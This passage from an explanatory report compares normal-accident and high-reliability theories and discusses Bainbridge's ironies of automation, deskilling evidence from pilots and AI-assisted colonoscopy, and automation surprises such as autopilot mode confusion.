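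Air traffic control achieved its record differently, through long training, careful selection and stable teams. Weick and his co-authors later wrote that staff in such organisations worry about failure, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from errors, and defer to experience.

#### Objections to the carrier evidence

Leveson and colleagues reply that these systems were neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with limited, controlled handovers, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay its aircraft or send them elsewhere. If they are right, the good records support Perrow, who expects loosely coupled systems to be manageable.

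The sailor's power to stop a landing depends on similar slack. A pilot who abandons a landing avoids the danger on the deck and flies around for another attempt, and there is usually little traffic near a carrier. At a busy airport, the same manoeuvre has brought aircraft too close to others taking off from a crossing runway. The pilot and each controller may know too little to prevent this on their own, so the airport has to change its procedures or its runways.

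The researchers' selection of cases is also a problem, because studying organisations with good records cannot show that those with bad records lack the same habits. Dulac and colleagues add that, under Roberts's test, an organisation counts as high-reliability if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Almost any dangerous organisation that the public allows to operate would pass, and the accident rate for carrier landings is relatively high.

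The carriers also had unusually favourable conditions. The Navy could cancel a peacetime exercise in bad weather with little loss, whereas a chemical company loses money when it stops production. Leveson and colleagues also call the carriers' technology stable. That is fair of the equipment, but it does not explain how the Navy coped with constant crew turnover, which remains the most impressive part of its record.

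Good habits can disappear quickly, too. APSF (2003), an anaesthesia safety foundation's newsletter, describes how crew members on the US submarine *Greeneville* failed to question their commander, as their jobs required. In its account, the submarine went from a high-reliability to a low-reliability organisation within hours. The original studies also covered only part of what each organisation did. *Organizing for Reliability* acknowledges that flight operations do not necessarily represent a whole aircraft carrier, whose crew must also navigate, handle weapons and feed 6,000 people.

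High-reliability theory thus provides useful evidence about how management can lower the risk of an accident during a system's life. That evidence bears much less on the claim that an accident will eventually happen, because no finite run of safe years can disprove it.

### Sagan's comparison on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. Leveson and colleagues note that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, so on the surface the system looks like a success for high reliability theory.

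A false alarm in 1979 shows how close such incidents could come to disaster. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, recounts that data from a training tape entered the missile-warning computers just as a circuit briefly failed at a ground station. The computers reported a major Soviet attack, and the United States started taking steps to retaliate. Designers could hardly have predicted that the two events would coincide.

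According to Perrow, Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate. Training was often ineffective, and organisations frequently failed to learn from accidents or drew lessons that made things worse. Units protected their own interests, and production pressure and a macho culture undermined safety. Sagan also stressed that people have limited attention and knowledge, so organisations in uncertain conditions may match problems with solutions almost at random. Perrow took these findings as a further reason to expect accidents, but he was not a neutral judge because his own theory was part of the dispute.

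Leveson and colleagues are less sure which side won. They observe that readers can take the same near misses as proof of good luck or of robust defences. In every near miss, at least one safeguard failed and something else prevented the disaster, but the outcome alone does not show whether that protection was planned. Sagan's findings about learning are stronger evidence, because they hold whether or not a weapon ever went off. According to high-reliability theory, dangerous organisations can stay safe by learning from their errors, but Sagan found that a well-funded military organisation often failed to do so.

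In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins objects that adding group interests and power to Perrow's theory replaces it instead of extending it. The distinction matters in practice because, if a unit hides its mistakes to protect itself, a reformer might change the incentives or bring in outside inspectors without having to abandon the technology.

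### Accidents as inadequate control

Leveson's own account begins with the hazard. Engineers state the limits that must hold for the system to stay safe, which she calls safety constraints. For example, the power must never be on while the door to a high-voltage source is open. An accident happens when nothing adequately enforces such a constraint. The cause may be a broken part, but it may also be a harmful interaction between working parts or a decision by managers.

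Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes), treats an organisation as layers of controllers, from the software in a machine up to managers, regulators and legislators. Each layer imposes constraints on the one below and needs feedback on whether they are working. Each controller, human or machine, also relies on a model of what it is controlling, and many accidents happen when that model is wrong. The lander's software was controlling the speed of descent, but in its model the craft was already on the ground. An engineer using STAMP would look for this kind of missing or misleading feedback before launch.

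Control can also weaken over time. Before the leak at Bhopal, the plant's owners had switched off refrigeration, postponed maintenance and cut staff. Leveson writes that if one maintenance error had not triggered the disaster, something else would have. She considers an accident practically inevitable, but only given how far people had let the plant deteriorate. Perrow makes a stronger claim about well-run plants. He describes the purest system accident as one in which nobody did anything seriously wrong.

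Leveson rejects Perrow's conclusion because she thinks risk depends on the particular design, the hazard and the remaining uncertainty, all of which people can change. But she also writes that engineers are attempting to build systems too complex for anyone to manage intellectually, partly because software makes it easy to connect so many parts. Some of those systems may be as unsafe as Perrow feared, but she sees that as a reason to simplify them or not to build them in their present form.

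Most of the evidence for her alternative shows only that people can use it. In a study of NASA's plans to return to the Moon, her group's simulations indicated that trying to speed up development would seriously damage safety and, because of extra rework, shorten the schedule by less than 2 per cent. That result is useful to a manager, but it comes from a model. Almost any accident can look like inadequate control in hindsight, so a convincing test would have to compare accident rates in similar organisations with and without the method.

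### Vague concepts and few tests

Hopkins also argues that Perrow's theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are so poorly defined that it is unclear what it covers, and that it appears to be wrong in some crucial respects. Perrow concedes the first point. This weakens a theory about catastrophic technology, because it means the theory does not explain Bhopal or Chernobyl.

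The charge of vagueness is more serious. Perrow lists features but gives no rule for weighing one against another. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, he admits that he may have placed some systems on his grid partly from a rough idea of how often they had system accidents. If so, the grid cannot explain how often those systems have such accidents. Perrow recognised the circularity and called for more rigorous concepts to be tested on new systems.

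Leveson and colleagues compare Perrow's grid with accident records. Commercial aircraft have very few accidents although Perrow considers them complex and tightly coupled, while mining, which he places much lower on the grid, has historically been very dangerous. They also say that he puts manufacturing among the safer systems even though refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. The manufacturing example is mistaken because his grid lists chemical plants separately, near nuclear plants. The comparison with mining does not refute him either, because he predicts only where system accidents will happen and regards most mining accidents as component failures. To test his prediction properly, researchers would need to count system accidents in each industry, using a definition that does not depend on the grid.

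Frederick Wolf's *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) notes that the theory had rarely been tested since 1984 and applies a statistical test to this industry. In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) examined 70 refineries in the United States from 1993 to 1997. He treated the availability of resources as an organisational factor associated with coupling, which fits Perrow's view that spare staff and supplies provide slack. He found a statistically significant relationship between resources and reliability (p = .01), meaning that if there were no real relationship, a pattern at least this strong would appear by chance in about 1 in 100 such samples.

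Wolf regards the theory as validated, and Perrow welcomed an earlier study by Wolf and a co-author as support. The result is encouraging for a theory that critics had called unmeasurable, but high-reliability theorists would also expect a refinery with more resources to run more reliably. A p-value does not give the size of the effect and, as Leveson insists, reliability is different from safety. The study supports a link between slack and performance within one industry, but it does not show that system accidents are inevitable or that better management could not prevent them.

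### Software that was unsafe before anyone used it

Perrow and the high-reliability theorists mostly study how organisations run the systems they already have. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues that both overlook how the military buys and develops software. Much of it comes from contractors who follow a "waterfall" process, which moves in a fixed order from written requirements through design and development to testing and use. The people who will operate the system have little say until the end, when changes are expensive. Other writers had attributed two of the accidents Ding examines to complexity or poorly trained crews.

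#### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them and mistook it for a fighter. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

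The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out, an operator had to compare altitude readings taken at different times and subtract them mentally, on paper or with a calculator, in the middle of a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served in the Vietnam War on ships with similar systems, had argued in the 1970s for adding an indicator of altitude change, without success. He recalled that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours.

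Perrow's theory can explain part of the accident. In one reconstruction, Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier far away. When the crew asked about the old number, they may have received the Navy aircraft's altitude. This looks like an unforeseen interaction in a system that allowed no time to investigate. Ding replies that developers should have anticipated the danger of changing numbers automatically, or at least provided an alert. Another explanation is that the crew mistook the falling distance to the aircraft for a falling altitude, which would again suggest a problem with the display.

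The Navy's official report runs to 153 pages and refers to the captain more than 70 times. It never mentions RCA.

#### The Patriot

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system was involved in three friendly fire incidents, a quarter of its 12 engagements. A Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado and killed its crew of two. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired at the battery and destroyed it, but nobody was killed. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

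The F/A-18 case fits Perrow's theory best. When several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their signals could combine to produce a false ballistic missile track. This effect played no part in the other two incidents. The system had already had difficulty telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones in training exercises. Operational tests had also shown that it could mistake an aircraft for a missile designed to attack radars, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor covered it in operators' training. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with decades of experience of the Patriot, traced these problems to a development process in which users did not evaluate the system until its design was almost finished.

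An earlier Patriot accident seems even more preventable. In 1991 a battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers, because of a timing error that grew the longer the battery's computer ran. Specialists had already written a correction but had not given it priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

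#### What acquisition can explain

Ding's cases are strongest as evidence against the claim that no design could have prevented such accidents, because in several of them someone had identified the fault or missing feature beforehand. They do not show that involving users earlier would have revealed every dangerous interaction, and Ding accepts that users cannot anticipate every situation. He also allows that poor development may make a system complex and tightly coupled in the first place. If so, his theory explains the origin of the conditions that Perrow blames for accidents.

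The selection of cases limits the argument. All four are American and three are accidents, so we cannot tell from them how many waterfall projects produced safe software. Perrow similarly criticises accident investigators for rarely examining plants where the same conditions were present and nothing happened. Ding's fourth case is a success, the Air Force's planning software for the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. Its developers worked closely with users, and when the number of flights overloaded the software, they made several repairs within 12 hours. But this was a single 17-day operation, and a scheduling fault there would have had different consequences from a missile launch.

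After the Patriot accidents, a Pentagon task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control. But Ding doubts that even experienced crews could have reduced the danger much. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and little information with which to overrule the system's identification of the aircraft.

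## Why supervisors of automation struggle to take over

Twenty years before the Patriot shot down the Tornado, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why a crew in that position is likely to fail. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from aircraft. Engineers automate a plant partly because they regard its operators as unreliable, but the more advanced the automation becomes, the more crucial the operators' remaining contribution may be. Bainbridge called this an irony, meaning a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what people expect.

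### The tasks designers leave over

Designers who want to remove the operator automate every task they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody has thought much about supporting. In a process plant, for example, normal running and shutdown may be automatic while start-up and abnormal conditions stay manual. The operator then has little to do on an ordinary day and has to take over when something has gone wrong. Bainbridge argues that at that moment the operator should be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation tends to make the operator less skilled and busier.

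In some designs, the operator only watches the automation and calls a supervisor if it misbehaves. The supervisor then has the same problem, because they also cannot take over without recent practice.

Operators may recognise the problem themselves. Bainbridge knew of one plant where the night shift switched the process to manual control when no managers were present. She thought operators valued their skill because it assured them that they could take over if needed. Without that skill, the job is both very boring and very responsible. This is only one anecdote, but the workers in it gave up an easier shift to stay in practice.

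### Watching a machine that seldom fails

Bainbridge, citing experiments from as early as 1950, argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the display, and someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. To keep operators attentive, managers sometimes require them to write down readings, but people can copy a number without noticing what it is.

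Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people notice an automated monitor's mistakes. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant-reliability group were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures than those in the alternating group.

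But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, no matter how reliable the routine was. This changes Bainbridge's explanation somewhat, because the participants could watch a display well but stopped checking the automated task when they had other work to do. Giving a control-room operator extra duties to fill the quiet hours may therefore make them a worse monitor. However, the sessions lasted no longer than Bainbridge's half hour, so the experiments do not show that anyone could stay alert through a quiet night.

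Deliberately varying the machine's reliability would be a poor remedy outside the laboratory because, as Bainbridge points out, operators would stop trusting a computer that failed more often. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it either.

### Faults that automation hides

Even an attentive operator can miss a fault while the automatic controller is compensating for it. If a fault slowly pushes a temperature or an aircraft's heading away from its target, the controller pushes it back, and the reading stays normal. The fault grows until the controller can no longer compensate, and the operator then has to deal with the whole problem at once. Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way until it is beyond control.

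Norman describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 whose outer right engine slowly lost power during a flight in 1985. This would have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. The crew then had too little time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control, and it was severely damaged.

In another of Norman's cases, which a captain reported to NASA in 1987, the crew found the fault sooner. The second officer noticed that one fuel tank was emptying although all three engines were drawing from a different one. The captain sent him to look at the wing and then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer switched off the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. Fuel was pouring from the wing, and the autopilot had been correcting for an imbalance of about 2,000 pounds without alerting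 the crew. All three men could see the turned wheel, but none of them paid attention to it until the fuel gauge showed a problem.

Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor the quantities they control for unusual movement, and that they fail obviously, because a gradual decline is hard to detect. She thought it a mistake to build machines that get worse gradually under strain, even though engineers often admire this in people. Norman wanted the autopilot to alert the crew when it was correcting more than usual.

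A third case from Norman shows that handing a task to a person does not guarantee better feedback. In 1979 the captain of a commuter aircraft became incapacitated, and may have died, while landing on Cape Cod. The first officer called out that they were too low and got no answer, but this captain hardly ever answered anyway, and the aircraft crashed. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew members took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

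### Losing track of the current state

Even an operator who notices a fault at once needs to know what the process was doing beforehand. Bainbridge observed that people who ran plants by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process. They used this time to work out what was likely to happen next and what they would do about it. An operator who has only been supervising and must take over quickly has to act on minimal information.

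Studies of driving suggest that the loss of awareness depends on what people do with the attention that automation frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, reports that drivers who were busy with other tasks were less aware of the situation than in manual driving, both with adaptive cruise control and in cars that did nearly all the driving. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the findings on partly automated cars as mixed. In some studies drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on, and studies disagree on whether it changes drivers' mental workload.

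Jamieson and Skraaning's reply to Kaber discusses a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant either a higher level of automation within one of Parasuraman's four functions or automation of a later function. The analysts ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking of people's results, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical).

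| Outcome | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation failed | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to help until it failed and to hurt afterwards. The harm was most likely to appear when the machine went from analysing information to selecting an action. For the clerk who checks payments for fraud, this happens when the software goes from scoring a payment to proposing to block it.

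The correlations measure how consistently results moved in one direction, not how much worse people became. The two negative correlations were barely statistically significant (p = .031 and .049, on one-tailed tests, which are more lenient), and several experiments found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the choice of studies reasonable but regard complex systems as essentially unpredictable. That view gives more reason to doubt predictions about any particular control room than to doubt the general trade-off, which Bainbridge had already identified in a different way.

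### Which skills fade

Experienced operators move a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions. Inexperienced operators overshoot, correct and overshoot again. Bainbridge argued that such control skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when. A formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may make the process swing, and then be unable to tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own corrections.

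She also argued that people recall what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a weak substitute for practice. She feared that the automated plants of the early 1980s were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that understanding.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested both kinds of skill. Sixteen airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator while the researchers switched off different parts of the automation. All had learned to fly by hand on basic instruments, but only two said they still practised it at least sometimes.

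The pilots had lost little of their skill at flying by hand. During the arrival phase, they missed 8 per cent of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots with the autopilot on. When they flew by hand, the figure was 23 per cent with a display that showed them how to move the controls and 15 per cent without it, but these differences were not statistically significant. They had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, missing 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

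The pilots did much worse at the mental part of flying. The researchers took away the computer that tracks the aircraft's position and had them navigate by radio beacons and paper charts. Nearly all could still tune in a beacon and fly to it. But four failed to set the correct course for the final approach, three descended below the permitted minimum height, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one of the 16 completed the exercise without a significant error. Casner told Inside Science that pilots without automation have to do the "flat-out intellectual work" of building a picture of the flight and updating it continually.

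The researchers also disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments and made instruments fail. Pilots almost always remarked that something was wrong, but many did not work out what. When the altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 followed it until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit worked. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 flew on until the stall warning sounded, and half the pilots set it off at least four times.

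Bainbridge was therefore more right about knowledge than about manual skill. In an older experiment that Casner and colleagues cite, pilots who had not flown for four months likewise kept most of their hand-eye skill but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and keep track of the aircraft. However, Casner and colleagues did not test their own pilots before they started using automation, so some of the errors may predate it. They also forbade the co-pilot to point out mistakes, which a co-pilot would do on a real flight.

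Every two minutes or so, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds drifted from the flight more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow the flight closely while the computer navigates keep skills that others lose by letting their minds wander. The study had 16 pilots and did not experimentally control their attention, so the reverse is also possible, since pilots who find navigation hard may be less inclined to follow it.

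### Colonoscopists working without AI

The most widely discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The software was on for some days and off for others, at random. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

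In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent). In the three months after, on days when the software was off, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

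The random choice of days does not protect this comparison from bias, because both groups of examinations were unaided and they differed in when they took place. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture. Busier doctors may also have hurried, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

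With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, which is also lower than the original unaided rate of 28.4 per cent, though not significantly so after adjustment. Yet across 20 randomised trials, such software raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If it had worked as well in Poland, with similar patients and equally capable doctors, the aided rate should have been well above 28.4 per cent. Something unrelated to the software may have lowered detection in early 2022. Budzyń and colleagues propose instead that exposure to AI had already weakened the doctors who worked unaided in the earlier trials, which made the software look more useful than it was.

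It is also unclear whether the Polish doctors lost skill or just tried less hard. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise a growth. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on the software become less motivated and less focused when it is switched off. If so, their detection rate might recover much faster than a pilot's sense of navigation.

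Other specialists are more optimistic. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, treats that study as reassuring. The two views could both be right, because a doctor could get better at working with the software and worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without the software in random order.

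### Checking a machine that decides better

Bainbridge considered one irony more serious than the problem of staying alert. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it works properly. She called this an impossible task. If engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more information and more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, and if the company bought the computer because human judgement was inadequate, that judgement is a poor test of the computer.

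Bainbridge mentions a study in which performance was worse with a computer's help than without it, because people still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Other people simply defer to the machine's recommendation, which creates difficulties for laws that require human approval.

Her argument is weaker where a result is easier to verify than to produce. For example, a doctor performing a colonoscopy can look closely at a spot the software has marked and decide whether it is a growth. But to catch a growth the software missed, the doctor still has to search the whole bowel as if there were no software.

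### Remedies and their limit

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impossible. A crude simulator is enough to teach a plant's basic behaviour, but people can learn fast, accurate reactions only on a realistic one. If operators must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace they can follow, even if these are technically less efficient. She also supported wiring the most important displays directly to the plant, so that operators would still have them if the computer failed.

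Training is also limited because no one can simulate a fault that no one has thought of. Bainbridge therefore wanted operators to practise general strategies for solving problems. The results from the 747 simulator partly support her view. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others, and Casner and colleagues suggest this may be because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge also found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

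Her advice on who should respond to a failure depends on how much time there is.

| Situation | Recommended response |
|---|---|
| Shutdown is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically |
| The process can wait several minutes | A person can work out what is happening and shut it down |
| There is less time, but more than a few seconds | A person buys time with thoroughly rehearsed actions, and automation performs any that will not fit |
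| The failure takes only a few seconds | Automation responds reliably, whatever the investment needed |

Her example of the last case is a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, the type at Three Mile Island. If no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she writes, "the process should not be built". Her argument is narrower than Perrow's case for abandoning nuclear power, because it depends on whether engineers can make one particular response fast and reliable enough, and they can investigate that before they build.

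The rule leaves open whether people should be able to interfere with the automatic response afterwards, as the operators at Three Mile Island did.

Operators get practice in controlling a process and thinking about it when alarms go off every day, but they get none when the automation almost never needs help. Bainbridge therefore suspected that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

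### The case for automating anyway

Norman, who was very worried about crews losing track of what their aircraft were doing, noted in 1989 that accident rates had fallen as airlines introduced automation, and that most people credited automation for the fall. Other things about flying changed over the same period, so the correlation does not show how much of the fall automation caused. But it would be hard to argue from those figures that automated airliners had become more dangerous overall.

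Automation can even help in an emergency. In one study that Bainbridge cites, pilots with an autopilot planned further ahead when something was wrong with the aircraft, apparently because they did not have to fly it at the same time. They planned less when the trouble came from conditions outside, which the autopilot was already handling.

Whether a loss of unaided skill outweighs such benefits depends partly on how often people have to work unaided. Suppose the colonoscopy software raises the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points when it is on, but using it lowers doctors' detection rate by 6.0 points when it is off. Doctors would still detect adenomas in more patients overall unless the software was off for more than 57 per cent of examinations. If the unaided doctors in the earlier trials had already lost those 6.0 points, however, the true gain is only 2.1 points, and it would disappear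 if the software was off for 26 per cent of examinations. These averages suit colonoscopy, where each missed growth harms one patient. They are less reassuring for an airliner or a reactor, where a single failed takeover can do more harm than years of smoother operation have prevented.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that work never happens exactly as its designers imagined, and that it succeeds because people adjust. They object that the field of human factors has always judged people too variable compared with machines, and has used training, procedures, design and automation to correct them. In one of their examples, anaesthetic teams in heart surgery received new equipment for monitoring patients. Before each operation, staff had to go through an elaborate routine to set up a screen on which they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They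 came to call it the "normal" screen, although it never appeared unless they set it up.

This criticism of the experiments on complacency and skill is fair, because they record the problems people miss but seldom the ones people fix. Bainbridge would have agreed with much of it, since she too thought that written procedures could not cover every situation and that operators had to fill the gaps. But respecting people's adaptability does not help a crew notice an engine failure that the autopilot is concealing. Hollnagel and Dekker agree that variability has to stay within acceptable limits, and want managers to find those limits by asking workers how they actually do the job. Operators in a highly automated plant may go years without taking over, so they have little experience of it to describe.

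## Automation surprise

Operators can take over only once they realise that something is wrong, and often their first clue is that the machine does something unexpected. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, call this an automation surprise. Their definition, from a 1997 chapter they wrote with Charles Billings, also covers cases where the machine doesn't do something the crew expected. Pilots typically ask questions such as "What is it doing now?" or "How did I get into this mode?"

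Automation can surprise its operators even when it works correctly. If a crew mistakenly sets an autopilot to level off at 5,000 feet instead of 6,000, the plane will level off 1,000 feet lower than they expect.

### How a surprise develops

Woods and Sarter found that surprises are most likely when three conditions come together:

1. The machine acts without an instruction immediately beforehand.
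2. The operators' mental model, meaning their understanding of how the machine behaves, has gaps.
3. The machine gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

One condition alone may cause little trouble. A lift can start moving without anyone inside pressing a button, but the passengers know that someone on another floor has called it, and a display shows where it is going.

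Many surprises involve modes, which are states of an automated system that determine how it responds to a given input. On a keyboard, for example, the same key types a small letter or a capital depending on whether caps lock is on. A mode error happens when someone acts as though the system were in a different mode, as people do when they type a password without noticing that caps lock is on.

The typist changed the mode directly by pressing the caps lock key. In an indirect mode change, the machine switches modes by itself because of earlier inputs, its internal logic or conditions it senses. A pilot can therefore correctly remember every instruction they gave the machine and still be wrong about its current mode. Sarter and Woods (1993) argued in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* that researchers needed to revise the concept of mode error as machines became more automated.

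Crews generally discover such a misunderstanding when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying past the point where it should have started to descend, rather than from the displays. The delay uses up much of the recovery window, the time between the start of a fault and the point after which people can no longer prevent or repair the harm. Suppose a crew has 60 seconds to correct a wrong mode. If they see the mode change on the display, they have nearly the whole minute, but if they notice it only from the aircraft's behaviour after 45 seconds, they have 15 seconds to work out the cause and respond.

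### Accidents that go sour

Woods and Sarter saw crews misunderstand the automation many times in simulators. These surprises also happen occasionally on airline flights, usually without significant consequences, but they have contributed to a small number of accidents.

Woods and Sarter describe some of these accidents as "going sour", an idea from research on incidents in operating theatres. A minor event starts a sequence from which the crew could in principle recover, but people and automation together turn the event into a serious one through wrong actions, omissions and misjudgements. Investigators call it "controlled flight into terrain" when a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. Woods and Sarter suggest that "managed flight into terrain" would describe some of these crashes better, since the automation was flying and the crew were supervising it.

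Going-sour accidents resemble Perrow's system accidents, which require several failures, but a going-sour accident can begin with a routine event in equipment that works as designed.

Automation also tends to be harder to manage when a flight becomes unusual or hurried. The crew then have more to monitor and discuss, and if the automation is awkward to instruct, it adds work when they have the least time for it. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that the most important thing for pilots to learn was when to switch the automation off, but knowing this helps only if the pilots notice the problem.

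Woods and Sarter give two reasons why such accidents are rare. Pilots and airlines develop ways around the automation's weaknesses, for instance by avoiding certain features in difficult situations. Several other things usually have to go wrong too, such as fatigue, poor teamwork or a late handover of control. Woods and Sarter suggest recognising a going-sour accident by whether reviewers later ask why nobody put the available information together. This is a weak test, because people can ask that about almost any accident once they know how it ended.

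### A climb that did not stop

*An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) analyses a surprise that Palmer had reported from a NASA study. In the study, 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators.

One crew had abandoned a landing, levelled off at 2,100 feet and received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain entered 5,000 feet as the limit, which armed the autopilot to level off there, and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute. At about 4,000 feet he pressed a button that made the autopilot hold a steady airspeed instead. Three seconds later, the autopilot automatically entered altitude capture, a mode that eases the aircraft into level flight.

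A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to request a climb of about 4,000 feet a minute. This cancelled the level-off, and the aircraft kept climbing. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," he said as the aircraft passed the limit. He pressed the altitude-hold button, and it levelled off at about 5,500 feet. On a real flight, the aircraft could have entered airspace that controllers had assigned to another aircraft.

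Even then, the captain misunderstood what had happened. The level-off had armed, but his adjustment had cancelled it. Nobody could have read a display in the tenth of a second before he turned the wheel, so closer monitoring would not have prevented the command. It might have helped him correct the mistake in the next 15 seconds or so.

#### The pilot's diagram and the autopilot's

Rushby and colleagues represented both the autopilot and a pilot's likely understanding of it as state machines. A state machine consists of the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another.

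The pilot's diagram has three states: holding an altitude, climbing without a limit and climbing to a limit. Arming the limit moves the aircraft from the second state to the third. If the pilot then changes the speed, the aircraft climbs differently but still stops climbing at the limit and holds that altitude.

The autopilot's diagram has a fourth state, altitude capture. When the aircraft nears the limit, the autopilot enters capture and disarms the limit, because capture levels the aircraft off. If nothing else happens, the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude and holds it. But if the pilot changes the speed during capture, the autopilot goes back to climbing with the limit still disarmed.

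| Event | State in the pilot's diagram | State in the autopilot's diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot arms the limit | Climbing to a limit | Climbing to a limit |
| The aircraft nears 5,000 feet | Climbing to a limit | Altitude capture, limit disarmed |
| The pilot changes the climb speed | Climbing to a limit | Climbing without a limit |
| The aircraft reaches 5,000 feet | Holding altitude | Climbing without a limit |

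The diagrams differ in the second row, but the aircraft would still level off in both, so a pilot can safely ignore how capture works until something interrupts it. From the third row onwards, the pilot's diagram predicts the wrong behaviour.

### Finding the disagreement with a model checker

A person can find this mistake by comparing two small diagrams, but real autopilots have far more states. A model checker is software that explores every state a system can reach and looks for any that break a given rule. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applied a model checker called Murphi to the altitude-capture case.

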